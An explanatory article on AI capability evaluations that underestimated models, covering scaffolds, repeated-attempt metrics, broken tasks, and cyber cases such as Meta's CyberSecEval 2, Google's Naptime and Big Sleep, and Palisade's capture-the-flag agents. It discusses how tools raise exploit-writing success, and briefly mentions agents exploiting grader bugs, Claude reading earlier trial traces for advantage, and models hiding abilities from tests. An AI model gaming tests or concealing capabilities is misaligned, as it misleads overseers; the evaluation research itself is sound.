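# AI evaluations that were later shown to have underestimated model capability

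## How a test score can fall short of what a model can do

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and scoring its output according to a rule. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks and scoring rules, which lets people compare models. Developers, government institutes and academics run these tests to find out what a model can do, and usually publish the percentage of tasks it solved. Some of these percentages have turned out to be too low. The same model did much better on the same tasks once someone supplied a missing tool, allowed more attempts or fixed a test that rejected correct answers.

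Underestimates matter because people act on low scores. A developer that sees its model fail at planning a cyberattack has a reason to release it. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers therefore sets a standard for testing. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the Code as requiring signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, attempts and settings. Researchers also use scores to estimate how fast AI is advancing. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines benchmark results into one index and checks it for acceleration, which could be an early sign that AI systems have begun to automate AI research. If testers elicited less of what the newest models can do than they did with familiar ones, the index would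 show a slowdown that had not happened.

### The parts of an evaluation

In one kind of programming test, each task consists of a bug report, a copy of the software containing the bug, and a condition for success. The model is the trained network, which by itself only reads and writes text. To let it open files and run commands, testers add a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. The model and scaffold together make an agent. The harness is the infrastructure that starts the tasks, runs the agent in a sealed-off computing environment, enforces limits and records scores. The grader is the test, rule or judge that marks a result right or wrong. For code, it is usually a set of automatic checks that run the repaired program.

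During a run the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output or the error message, and the model reads that and writes the next command. This can take a handful of steps or, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note, thousands. It ends when the model submits its work or when the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Everything the agent saw, wrote and did goes into the run log, but the grader normally looks only at the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, has the example of an agent that ends a conversation by announcing that it has booked a flight. What counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. (Usage varies: Anthropic's guide writes "agent harness" for the scaffold, and other authors simply write "harness".)

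### A score belongs to the whole arrangement

A leaderboard lists a score under a model's name, but the score also depends on the scaffold, the software that runs the model. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems that users reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) broke down the public submissions by model and scaffold. For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst results was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks. By comparison, the top thirty entries on the leaderboard were within 8.8 points of one another.

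These figures probably overstate the effect of the scaffold itself, because different teams made the submissions at different times and with different amounts of effort. Even when a team resubmitted the same scaffold and model, the score changed by a median of 5.4 points. In more direct comparisons, though, the scaffold still affects scores. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, switching only the scaffold changes the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from SWE-bench Pro, a harder related benchmark, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product.

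A fixed allowance for each scaffold can't correct for this, because a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Of two scaffolds that Liu and colleagues compared, one did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o. The size of the problem also depends on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) puts the agreement across scaffolds on which models are best at 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce scientific results, and at 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark. The web-browsing estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

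Less visible parts of the test setup can also lower a score. Outside testers often reach a model through a company that hosts it, and Epoch AI found hosts that returned empty or truncated answers, or rejected requests because too many had arrived. If the harness counts these failures as wrong answers, the score drops for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic describes how a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Some other choices make little difference. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on 198 hard science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance with so few questions.

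### What a success proves and what a failure proves

A model can do something if it does so reliably under some reasonable setup. A demonstration proves the ability, but a failure rules out only the setup that was tested, so a score is just a lower bound on what the model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish their capability results as lower bounds, together with the testing conditions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) goes further and argues that behavioural tests give no upper bound unless the model cooperates, since a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it.

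A score can also overstate what a model can do, because an agent may find the answer online, exploit a bug in the grader or get lucky. In some internal tests, Anthropic noticed that Claude gained an advantage by reading traces of earlier trials in the version history. A higher score on a retest therefore deserves as much suspicion as a low first score.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use cognitive science's distinction between performance, how well a system behaves on a task, and competence, its capacity to succeed under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material but fails the exam out of nerves is competent but performs badly. Researchers readily accept that a language model can perform well without competence, they observe, but seldom consider the reverse. Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of reading every failure as a lack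 of ability "auxiliary oversight". In one of their examples, a model often does worse when asked outright which of two sentences is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The question requires the model to pass judgement on sentences, which grammatical ability does not require. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found such gaps in tests of analogy, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar, with the widest gaps in smaller models.

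This reasoning would excuse any failure if taken far enough. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over analogy puzzles made of letter strings. Language models of the time did well on these puzzles until Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which those models did badly unless they could run code. That reply excuses the models only if counting isn't part of the ability being tested, and the tester has to decide whether it is, because no further experiment can settle the question.

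A model's failure becomes evidence of a real limitation once the tester has looked for other explanations. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, advises evaluators to use the highest-performing version of the model and scaffold they have, and then to sort the remaining failures. "Spurious" failures are easy to fix and reveal no real limitation, while a failure with no obvious fix is evidence of one. If the concern is misuse, the tester has to search as thoroughly as an opponent would. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes red teams that stand in for a user who builds scaffolds around a model for a dangerous task. The evidence is stronger if a reference solution (a known correct answer) shows that the task can be passed, and a run log shows that the agent had what it needed but still failed.

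A test can also miss an ability by allowing too few attempts. If a model fails all of ten independent attempts, its true success rate per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. If it fails all of a hundred, the limit is about 3%. These limits assume independence, which attempts lack if they run into the same defect. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model never passes a task in a hundred attempts, the task is most often broken.

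### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task on 75% of its attempts, the chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.25³, or 1.6%, so its pass@3 is 98.4%. Its pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42.2%. For a single attempt, both measures are 75%.

In practice nobody knows the true rate. Testers run n attempts, count c successes, and ask what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success, or nothing but successes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimate for pass@k, and Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, added pass^k:

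pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. If a model succeeds on four of ten attempts at a task, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three attempts. Of these, 20 contain no success and 4 contain only successes. Pass@3, the share of groups with at least one success, is therefore 83.3%, and pass^3, the share with only successes, is 3.3%. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

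An agent that scores 50% on first attempts may always solve half the tasks and never solve the others, in which case extra attempts change nothing. Or it may solve every task half the time, in which case allowing three attempts raises the score to 87.5%. On Yao and colleagues' simulated retail desk in 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, that figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others.

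A high pass@k shows a usable ability only if the user has a way to pick out a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. Their model Codex-S, long since obsolete, solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one sample, and 77.5% when the tests could be used to choose among 100. Choosing the sample with the highest average probability under the model gave 44.5%. A programmer with a good test suite has a similar way to find a correct answer that a patient asking for a diagnosis lacks.

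### Tasks that nobody can pass

Extra attempts don't help with a task whose grader rejects every correct answer. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible to pass, perhaps because the instructions omit something the grader checks or because the answer key is wrong. An agent that solves 75% of the other 80 passes 60 tasks, so its published score is 60%.

If a fraction u of the tasks is unpassable and the agent solves a fraction a of the rest, its score is a × (1 − u). The loss is u × a, so it grows with ability. When u is 20%, an agent that solves 10% of the passable tasks loses two points, and one that solves 95% loses nineteen. A flawless agent would score only 80%, which a reader could easily mistake for a limit of the technology.

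Correcting the score can also make it too high. The agent in the example failed 40 tasks, of which 20 were broken and 20 were sound. If an auditor inspects only the failures and mistakenly discards ten sound tasks along with the 20 broken ones, the score becomes 60 out of 70, or 86%.

Real benchmarks can be worse than the invented example. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is equivalent to 10.4 of 50 tasks before and 10.0 of 25 after, so the faulty tasks had added almost nothing to the average score. The researchers used low success rates to guide their search for faults, which is a reason for caution. But the AI judges that examined the runs were not shown the official pass or fail mark, and the researchers then checked each task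 by hand.

### What counts as an underestimate

In the strict sense, an evaluation is shown to have underestimated a model when a fair retest of the same model on the same task scores higher than the published result. A higher score from a newer model shows progress and does not make the old score wrong. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) makes this distinction in a survey of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Many of those papers tested an old model, or the cheaper member of a family whose stronger member was already available. Their scores may be accurate for the models tested, but they are a poor basis for statements about "AI". Weak test settings can produce an underestimate, and readers often cannot check those settings. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full state when the testing took place. Of the full-text papers on reasoning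 models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% disclose whether that mode was on.

Whether a retest is fair is partly a matter of judgement. If a model is searching for software vulnerabilities, it seems fair to give it the debugger that a human specialist would use, but unfair to tell it which file to look in, because finding the right place is much of the task. A correction may drop broken tasks, provided it drops them for every model and for reasons other than the model's failure. A retest that compares the best of many attempts with a single original attempt has changed the measure, and it counts only if something in real use could identify the best attempt. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, is harder to judge. METR's guidelines and the EU code both allow it as elicitation, but it alters the model, and with enough of it the retest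 measures abilities that the extra training added.

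## Vulnerability discovery tests without tools or feedback

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner would not allow, and an exploit is an input or piece of code that takes advantage of one. In April 2024, researchers at Meta published a test of how well language models could exploit flawed programs, and on some parts the models scored close to zero. In June, two researchers at Google repeated two parts of the test, giving the models a debugger and other tools. GPT-4 Turbo, which Meta had also tested, then solved every task in one of those parts within ten attempts. All the models involved are now obsolete, but the case is still useful because the published figures let readers separate the effects of tools, extra attempts and faults in the test.

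### Meta's test

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tests models on small flawed programs, which software generates at random so that no model could have memorised them. The programs are about a hundred lines long and written in the style of hacking competitions. Some require an input that satisfies a long series of conditions, some contain a database query that an attacker can tamper with, and some mishandle memory. For each program, the software also produces a reference solution, which is an input that triggers the flaw.

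Several of the tasks involve a buffer overflow. A buffer is memory that a program reserves for data of a certain length. If the program copies in a longer input without checking its length, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. In Meta's basic version, the model had to supply an input that changed a number stored nearby. Changing it at all earned half a mark, and changing it to a value within a set range earned a full mark. The model had to work out from the source code how the program arranges its memory, how long the input had to be to reach the number, and which characters would give it the right value.

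The model received the whole source file and had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, with a single field for the answer. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or see what its input had done. Bhatt and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4 because GPT-4 did not support JSON output. They asked each question several times and averaged the scores, which estimates how well a model does with one attempt.

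Most of the models scored zero on the buffer overflows and the database attacks, although GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% on the latter. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". But they thought the ability might grow, because models that were better at coding also did better on the exploits. They presented their results as a demonstration of the tests on a few models with default settings. Hugging Face's *CyberSecEval 2*, a post about the benchmark's public leaderboard, repeated the conclusion without mentioning that the models had worked without tools.

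Bhatt and colleagues observed that language models are weak at mathematical reasoning but can write code to make up for it. They made this point when discussing how people might abuse code interpreters, and did not apply it to the exploitation tests, which involve a lot of exact arithmetic.

### Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand (2024) worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities. Since mid-2023 the team had been developing Naptime, a scaffold for vulnerability research. Glazunov and Brand thought Meta's test made its tasks unrealistically difficult. A human researcher forms a hypothesis about where a program might break, tries an input, looks at what happened and adjusts. Under Meta's rules, an expert would have had to write the exact input that breaks the program after only reading the code.

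Glazunov and Brand set out five principles for testing models on vulnerability discovery. The model should have space to reason at length, because they had found that wordier, more explanatory answers were more accurate. It should work in an interactive environment, where it can correct near misses, and it should have the specialised tools that human researchers use. The tester should be able to verify solutions automatically and with certainty. Lastly, the model should make several independent attempts. This worked better than having it weigh several hypotheses within one run, which the team had hoped it would do but found very inefficient.

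Naptime implements the principles with four tools. The code browser shows the source code of a function or the places that refer to it. A Python tool runs short scripts, for example to convert a number into the bytes that a program expects. The debugger runs the program on a chosen input, pauses it at a chosen line and shows the values in memory at that point. The model uses the reporter to give up or to claim success. A claim of success triggers an automatic check, usually of whether the program crashes, so a persuasive but wrong answer gets no credit. Each run, or trajectory, can have up to 16 steps.

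Glazunov and Brand published one run log alongside GPT-4's answer to the same task under Meta's prompt. The program reads a number giving the length of a text, then the text itself. Under Meta's prompt, GPT-4 put ordinary letters where the length should have been. The program would read these as an enormous number, fail to find that much text and stop with an error. With Naptime, the model identified the unsafe copying step but made the same mistake in its first input. This time it saw the error message, worked out that the program had misread the layout, corrected the input and triggered the overflow on the next try.

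### Separating the tools from the attempts

Before they used any tools, Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's original prompt to check that they got similar results. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 on the buffer overflows in Meta's paper and scored 0.02 in the rerun. They then allowed 10 and 20 attempts per task with each method and counted the best one, as in pass@k. Besides two of Meta's models they tested two of Google's own, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the original paper had left out. These were the scores on the buffer overflows:

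| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Switching GPT-4 Turbo to Naptime raised its score on one attempt from 0.02 to 0.71. Allowing 20 attempts with the original prompt raised it only to 0.20, so the tools helped far more than repetition. With Naptime and 20 attempts together, the model got full marks. A Naptime run is arguably more than a single attempt, because the model can try several inputs along the way, but a run has at most 16 steps, and 20 answers to the original prompt still scored less than a third as much as one run.

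Even the 0.20 score overstates how well the original prompt worked. Every success in those runs was a half mark, which a model could get by chance with an input whose length fell within a particular four-byte range. Half marks on 40% of the tasks make 0.20. The GPT models hit the range more often than Gemini because their answers varied more in length. Glazunov and Brand expected such scores to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.71 means it fully solved at least 42% of the tasks, since half marks on every task would give only 0.50.

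"Tools" is shorthand here for several changes. Naptime also let the model reason in writing, and Glazunov and Brand did not test the reasoning, the feedback, the Python scripts and the debugger separately. Perhaps Meta's prompt with room for reasoning would have recovered a good part of the gain, but we can't tell from these figures.

They summarised their result as an improvement of up to 20 times. That figure compares a score of 1.00, the best of 10 or 20 attempts with Naptime, to the 0.05 in Meta's paper, which is an average over single attempts. With 20 attempts on each side, GPT-4 Turbo's score improved fivefold. With one attempt on each side, it improved 14 times over Meta's 0.05, or about 35 times over the rerun's 0.02. Ratios vary this much when the starting score is close to zero. The absolute gains were more consistent, at 0.69 with one attempt and 0.80 with 20.

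Counting the best of 20 attempts is fair in this field, because a crash identifies the attempt that worked.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime, which suggests that the tools could not solve the tests on their own. Glazunov and Brand point out that a model must be capable enough to request the right code, write a valid script, run the program and report the result, all within one run. A simpler cause they found was that Meta's prompt, which they had kept in Naptime, did not mention that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When they added a sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it so that the program would output a score of 1.0, Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with 20 attempts. They expected a similar gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo but reported no test of it.

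The retest therefore also underestimated the smaller models. The added sentence is arguably a hint, but it does not reveal where the flaw is or how to reach it, and a person hired to look for vulnerabilities would know at least that much about the job.

### A better crash detector and an unintended solution

In the other tests that Glazunov and Brand repeated, which they call advanced memory corruption, the model had to make the program crash. Meta's setup missed some successes because a program that writes outside its buffer doesn't always crash. It may carry on with damaged data, depending on what was in the neighbouring memory, so a model could find the right flaw, trigger it and still fail the task. Glazunov and Brand rebuilt the programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory that it shouldn't. With the original prompt and one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo's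 score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 because the test now counted successes that it had been missing.

When they read through the results, they found a fault that had pushed scores up. A number of the programs contained a helper function with a sanity check, which aborted the program if it met a character that it did not expect. Since the grader accepted any crash, a model could pass by tripping the check, without going near the memory flaw. Glazunov and Brand removed the check and ran the tests again. GPT-4 Turbo's scores before and after were:

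| Version of the tasks | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 10 | Original prompt, 20 | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 | Naptime, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With crash detector | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Easy solution also removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Without the easy solution, Naptime's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The scores with the original prompt fell too, so the gap between the two methods at 20 attempts only narrowed, from 0.34 to 0.23. Gemini 1.5 Pro had hardly depended on the easy solution, so its score fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, which left it with the best score.

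In their introduction, Glazunov and Brand compare the 0.76 with 0.24, the top score in Meta's paper. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in that paper, so the 0.24 must belong to another model. With the same model, crash detector and number of attempts, and no easy solution, the score improves from 0.32 to 0.55. That improvement is large, but much less dramatic than the one on the buffer overflow tests.

The benefit of tools depended on the number of attempts. On a single attempt at the corrected tasks, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 0.26 to 0.32 and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.27 to 0.22. After 20 attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.58 with Naptime and 0.32 without. Scores with the original prompt had nearly stopped rising by then, presumably because the model kept giving similar answers, while separate runs with tools could pursue different hypotheses. An evaluator who tried the tools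 only once per task might well have concluded that they made no difference.

Scores also continued to rise beyond 20 attempts. On the tasks with the easy solution still available, 40 attempts raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score to 0.67 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's to 0.68. With 20 attempts, doubling the run length to 32 steps raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76. Some of these gains may again be due to the easy solution.

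### From small programs to SQLite

Glazunov and Brand thought tools like Naptime still needed substantial progress before they could matter to the daily work of security researchers. Every one of Meta's tasks contains a flaw that the model can reach through the program's direct input, but in a large real system, much of the work is finding where to look and understanding what an attacker could control. Glazunov and Brand compared solving the tasks to targeted fuzzing, in which a researcher runs one part of a program on many automatically generated inputs. They also repeated only the tests on memory flaws in C and C++, so their results did not challenge the low scores on database attacks.

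Bhatt and colleagues had written that reliably solving tasks like these would indicate a "significant breakthrough" in models' ability to exploit vulnerabilities. Two months later, GPT-4 Turbo met that standard on the buffer overflow tasks, but the team that achieved this result did not see it as a breakthrough. Meta's scores understated what the models could do, but its tasks were also too easy for high scores to support the conclusions its designers hoped to draw. The two teams held similar views of what models could do to real software in the spring of 2024.

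Project Zero then began working with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Naptime became Big Sleep. In the autumn of 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) tried the agent on SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team gave it a recent code change and asked it to look for related problems that the change might have left unfixed, rather than search all of SQLite for anything suspicious. They reasoned that where there has been one bug, there is probably another.

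The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.02 on Meta's buffer overflow tests after 20 attempts with the original prompt, though the run may have used a later release. The agent began with a vague hypothesis about the changed code. It adapted an existing test, which failed because its copy of SQLite lacked a component. It then looked for a built-in component to use instead, and its new test crashed the program in a different place from the one it had been investigating. The agent correctly explained that the crash happened because a function that expected a column number could not handle a special marker value. SQLite's developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before any official release included it. Google Project Zero believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

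Developers had fuzzed SQLite heavily for years without finding the bug, because one fuzzing setup left out the affected component and another used an older version of the code. The team then fuzzed a suitable version for 150 hours of processor time and still did not find it. They conceded that their fuzzer handles database queries poorly, and that a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. They did not report how many other runs had failed, so the find does not show how often Big Sleep would succeed.

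In its headline on the news, IT Pro told readers not to hold their breath for game-changing AI bug-hunting tools. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another memory flaw in SQLite, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025). This flaw was already in released versions, and Google said it had caught it before attackers could exploit it.

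### AI vulnerability discovery in late 2026

In April 2026, about a year and a half after IT Pro's headline, deSouza wrote for Google Cloud that general-purpose models can excel at finding vulnerabilities even when they weren't built for the task (*Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, 2026). Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview the same month. According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), AI systems have since been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found.

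Public disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat intelligence group. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports these figures and an expert projection of 96,000 for the whole year. The count passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. This count is only a rough guide to what AI can do, because it also depends on how many vendors report flaws and when. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) notes that high-risk flaws nearly tripled between January and August but made up only 3% of the total. Google attributed that increase to a wider range of affected vendors and concentrated bursts of disclosure.

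Individual projects are more direct evidence. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's system had reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and written 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit. According to Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, the system also wrote a patch for each flaw. Reproducing a flaw is easier than discovering it, but the contrast with the hundred-line programs of 2024 is still clear. Discovery no longer requires an expert. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free models to find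 a critical flaw in six hours, in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use.

Attackers have these abilities too, although so far they seem to use them mostly on flaws that others have already published. The number of flaws under attack each month rose from an average of 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Woollacott. Attacks on zero-days, flaws still unknown to the vendor, rose only from 8 to 11. Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a program before and after a patch and work out from the difference how to attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI research agent found on its own and that attackers were exploiting within four days of its disclosure.

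*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, January 2026) reported that models had written exploits for QuickJS, an engine that runs JavaScript programs. The exploits relied on known gaps in the software's protections, as human-written ones usually do. Heelan thought that models could probably solve the remaining problems too, now or soon, but that nobody could be sure without spending the tokens (the units of text that models read and write, and that users pay for). The size of the token budget matters in formal cyber tests for the same reason.

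Naptime's automatic check depended on a crash, which many serious flaws don't cause. In a logic bug, the program runs normally but does the wrong thing, such as granting access to the wrong person. In December, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that Anthropic had tried four ways to find logic bugs with AI and had found new flaws in macOS, Linux and the compiler for the Rust programming language.

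## Hacking competition tasks with few tools and attempts

In a capture-the-flag competition, each challenge hides a string of text, called the flag, in a file, a program or a deliberately vulnerable system. Competitors submit the flag to prove they solved the challenge. Security specialists train on these challenges, and AI testers have used them as benchmark tasks, partly because grading only requires comparing two strings.

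*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. Each task consists of an instruction, some files and the hidden flag. Agents could run commands and read the results from the start, unlike the models in Meta's vulnerability tests. Even so, the best published score more than doubled by the end of 2024.

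*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists the earlier results alongside its own. In the first test, in 2023, GPT-4 solved 40 of the benchmark's 100 tasks. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the benchmark in an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, usually quoted as 29%. In September, Abramovich and colleagues reported 72 out of 100 with EnIGMA, an agent with specialised security tools. In December, an agent built by Turtayev and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%, using GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models that are now long out of date.

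Google's report *Gemini* (2023) says the company's best models solved various entry-level challenges using a command shell, but all of them struggled with longer exploration and planning. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) reports that Gemini Ultra 1.0 did only marginally better on InterCode-CTF than Lemur-70B-Chat, an open model. But Palisade's agent often solved InterCode-CTF tasks in one or two turns, so much of the benchmark can't have needed long-range planning.

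### What Palisade changed

Turtayev and colleagues started with the benchmark's own agent. It had ten turns per task, each with one command and its output. Its context held only the last five turns, with every output cut to 500 characters. In the run logs, they found that agents often located the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it.

They let the agent see the whole run, with outputs of up to 3,500 characters, and raised the turn limit to 12 and later 30. They moved it to Kali Linux, a Linux version made for security work, and installed programs that the models had tried to use. They also used GPT-4o's structured output feature, which holds replies to a fixed format, so that the harness received valid commands and properly formatted flags.

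The other changes concerned how the model reasons. ReAct, an established prompting method, has the model write a thought before each command. The final agent added a plan, which o1-preview wrote before turn 12, and had five attempts at each task. Turtayev and colleagues also tried testing several candidate commands at each step and keeping the most promising, but this did no better.

### Newer models or a better setup

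Turtayev and colleagues also ran the original agent with several models. It solved these numbers of tasks out of 85:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 43 |
| o1-preview | 49 | not run |

GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 but initially solved fewer tasks, 26. With the final agent and five attempts, it solved 79 while writing the plans itself. The model was the same, so the whole increase came from the setup and the extra attempts. With the original agent, GPT-4o solved only 43 tasks in ten attempts, so the other changes account for about 36 more. Using o1-preview to write the plans added two tasks.

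*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes this as a rise from 40% to 92% with GPT-4o. But the 40% was GPT-4's score, from before GPT-4o existed. GPT-4o started at 26 of 85, or about 31%, so its gain was larger than the paper reports.

Palisade tested only OpenAI's models, so its results don't show how far Phuong and colleagues underestimated Gemini 1.0. Gemini might have gained as much as GPT-4o did, or almost nothing, like GPT-3.5 Turbo with Naptime. When GPT-4 was retested, it matched its published score of 40 successes with one attempt per task and reached 53 with ten.

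### What each change was worth

To find out which parts of the final agent mattered, Turtayev and colleagues altered one at a time:

| Alteration | Tasks solved out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No added programs or packages | 78 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds, not 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns, not 30 | 77 |
| Original command format, not structured output | 73 |
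| GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o | 71 |

Apart from the choice of model, the command format made the biggest difference. The agent solved eight fewer tasks with the original format, for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of security. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, solved 71 tasks when given five attempts and plans written by o1-preview, compared with 49 for o1-preview in one attempt with the original agent.

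The smaller differences may be due to chance. Turtayev and colleagues had noticed that an agent could solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another under identical settings. The agent also gets five attempts at each task in every row, which hides part of the drop in its success rate per attempt. If an alteration cuts that rate from 60% to 40% on a task, the chance of at least one success in five falls only from 99% to 92%. No row reduces the number of attempts, so the table doesn't show how much repeated attempts helped the final agent.

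Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement, but no row of their results table shows the effect of removing it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5, switching from a simpler method to ReAct raised the score on database tasks from 47.3% to 58.7% but lowered it on shell tasks from 46.5% to 20.5%. The comparison favored the simpler method, which kept trying until the grader accepted an answer, while the ReAct agent had to decide when it was finished. Even so, the shell result is a reason to doubt that ReAct helps on every kind of task.

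### Excluded tasks and remembered flags

Palisade left out 15 of the 100 tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required the agent to look at images, and one relied on a website that no longer matched the flag. The exclusions seem fair because they don't depend on whether a model failed, but they affect the comparison with earlier work. GPT-4's 40 successes are 40% of the full benchmark and 47% of the reduced one. EnIGMA's 72 successes would be 85% of the reduced benchmark if none were on excluded tasks, which would cut Palisade's lead from 23 points to 10. DeepMind's total is harder to reconstruct, because the exclusions that Turtayev and colleagues attribute to DeepMind leave 78 tasks, while the reported score is out of 81.

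Some of the perfect category scores also rest on very few tasks. Palisade's 100% in binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs) comes from a single task, because the other three were among those left out. The result for reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) is much firmer. GPT-4 solved 7 of 27 such tasks in 2023, and Palisade's agent solved 25 of 26.

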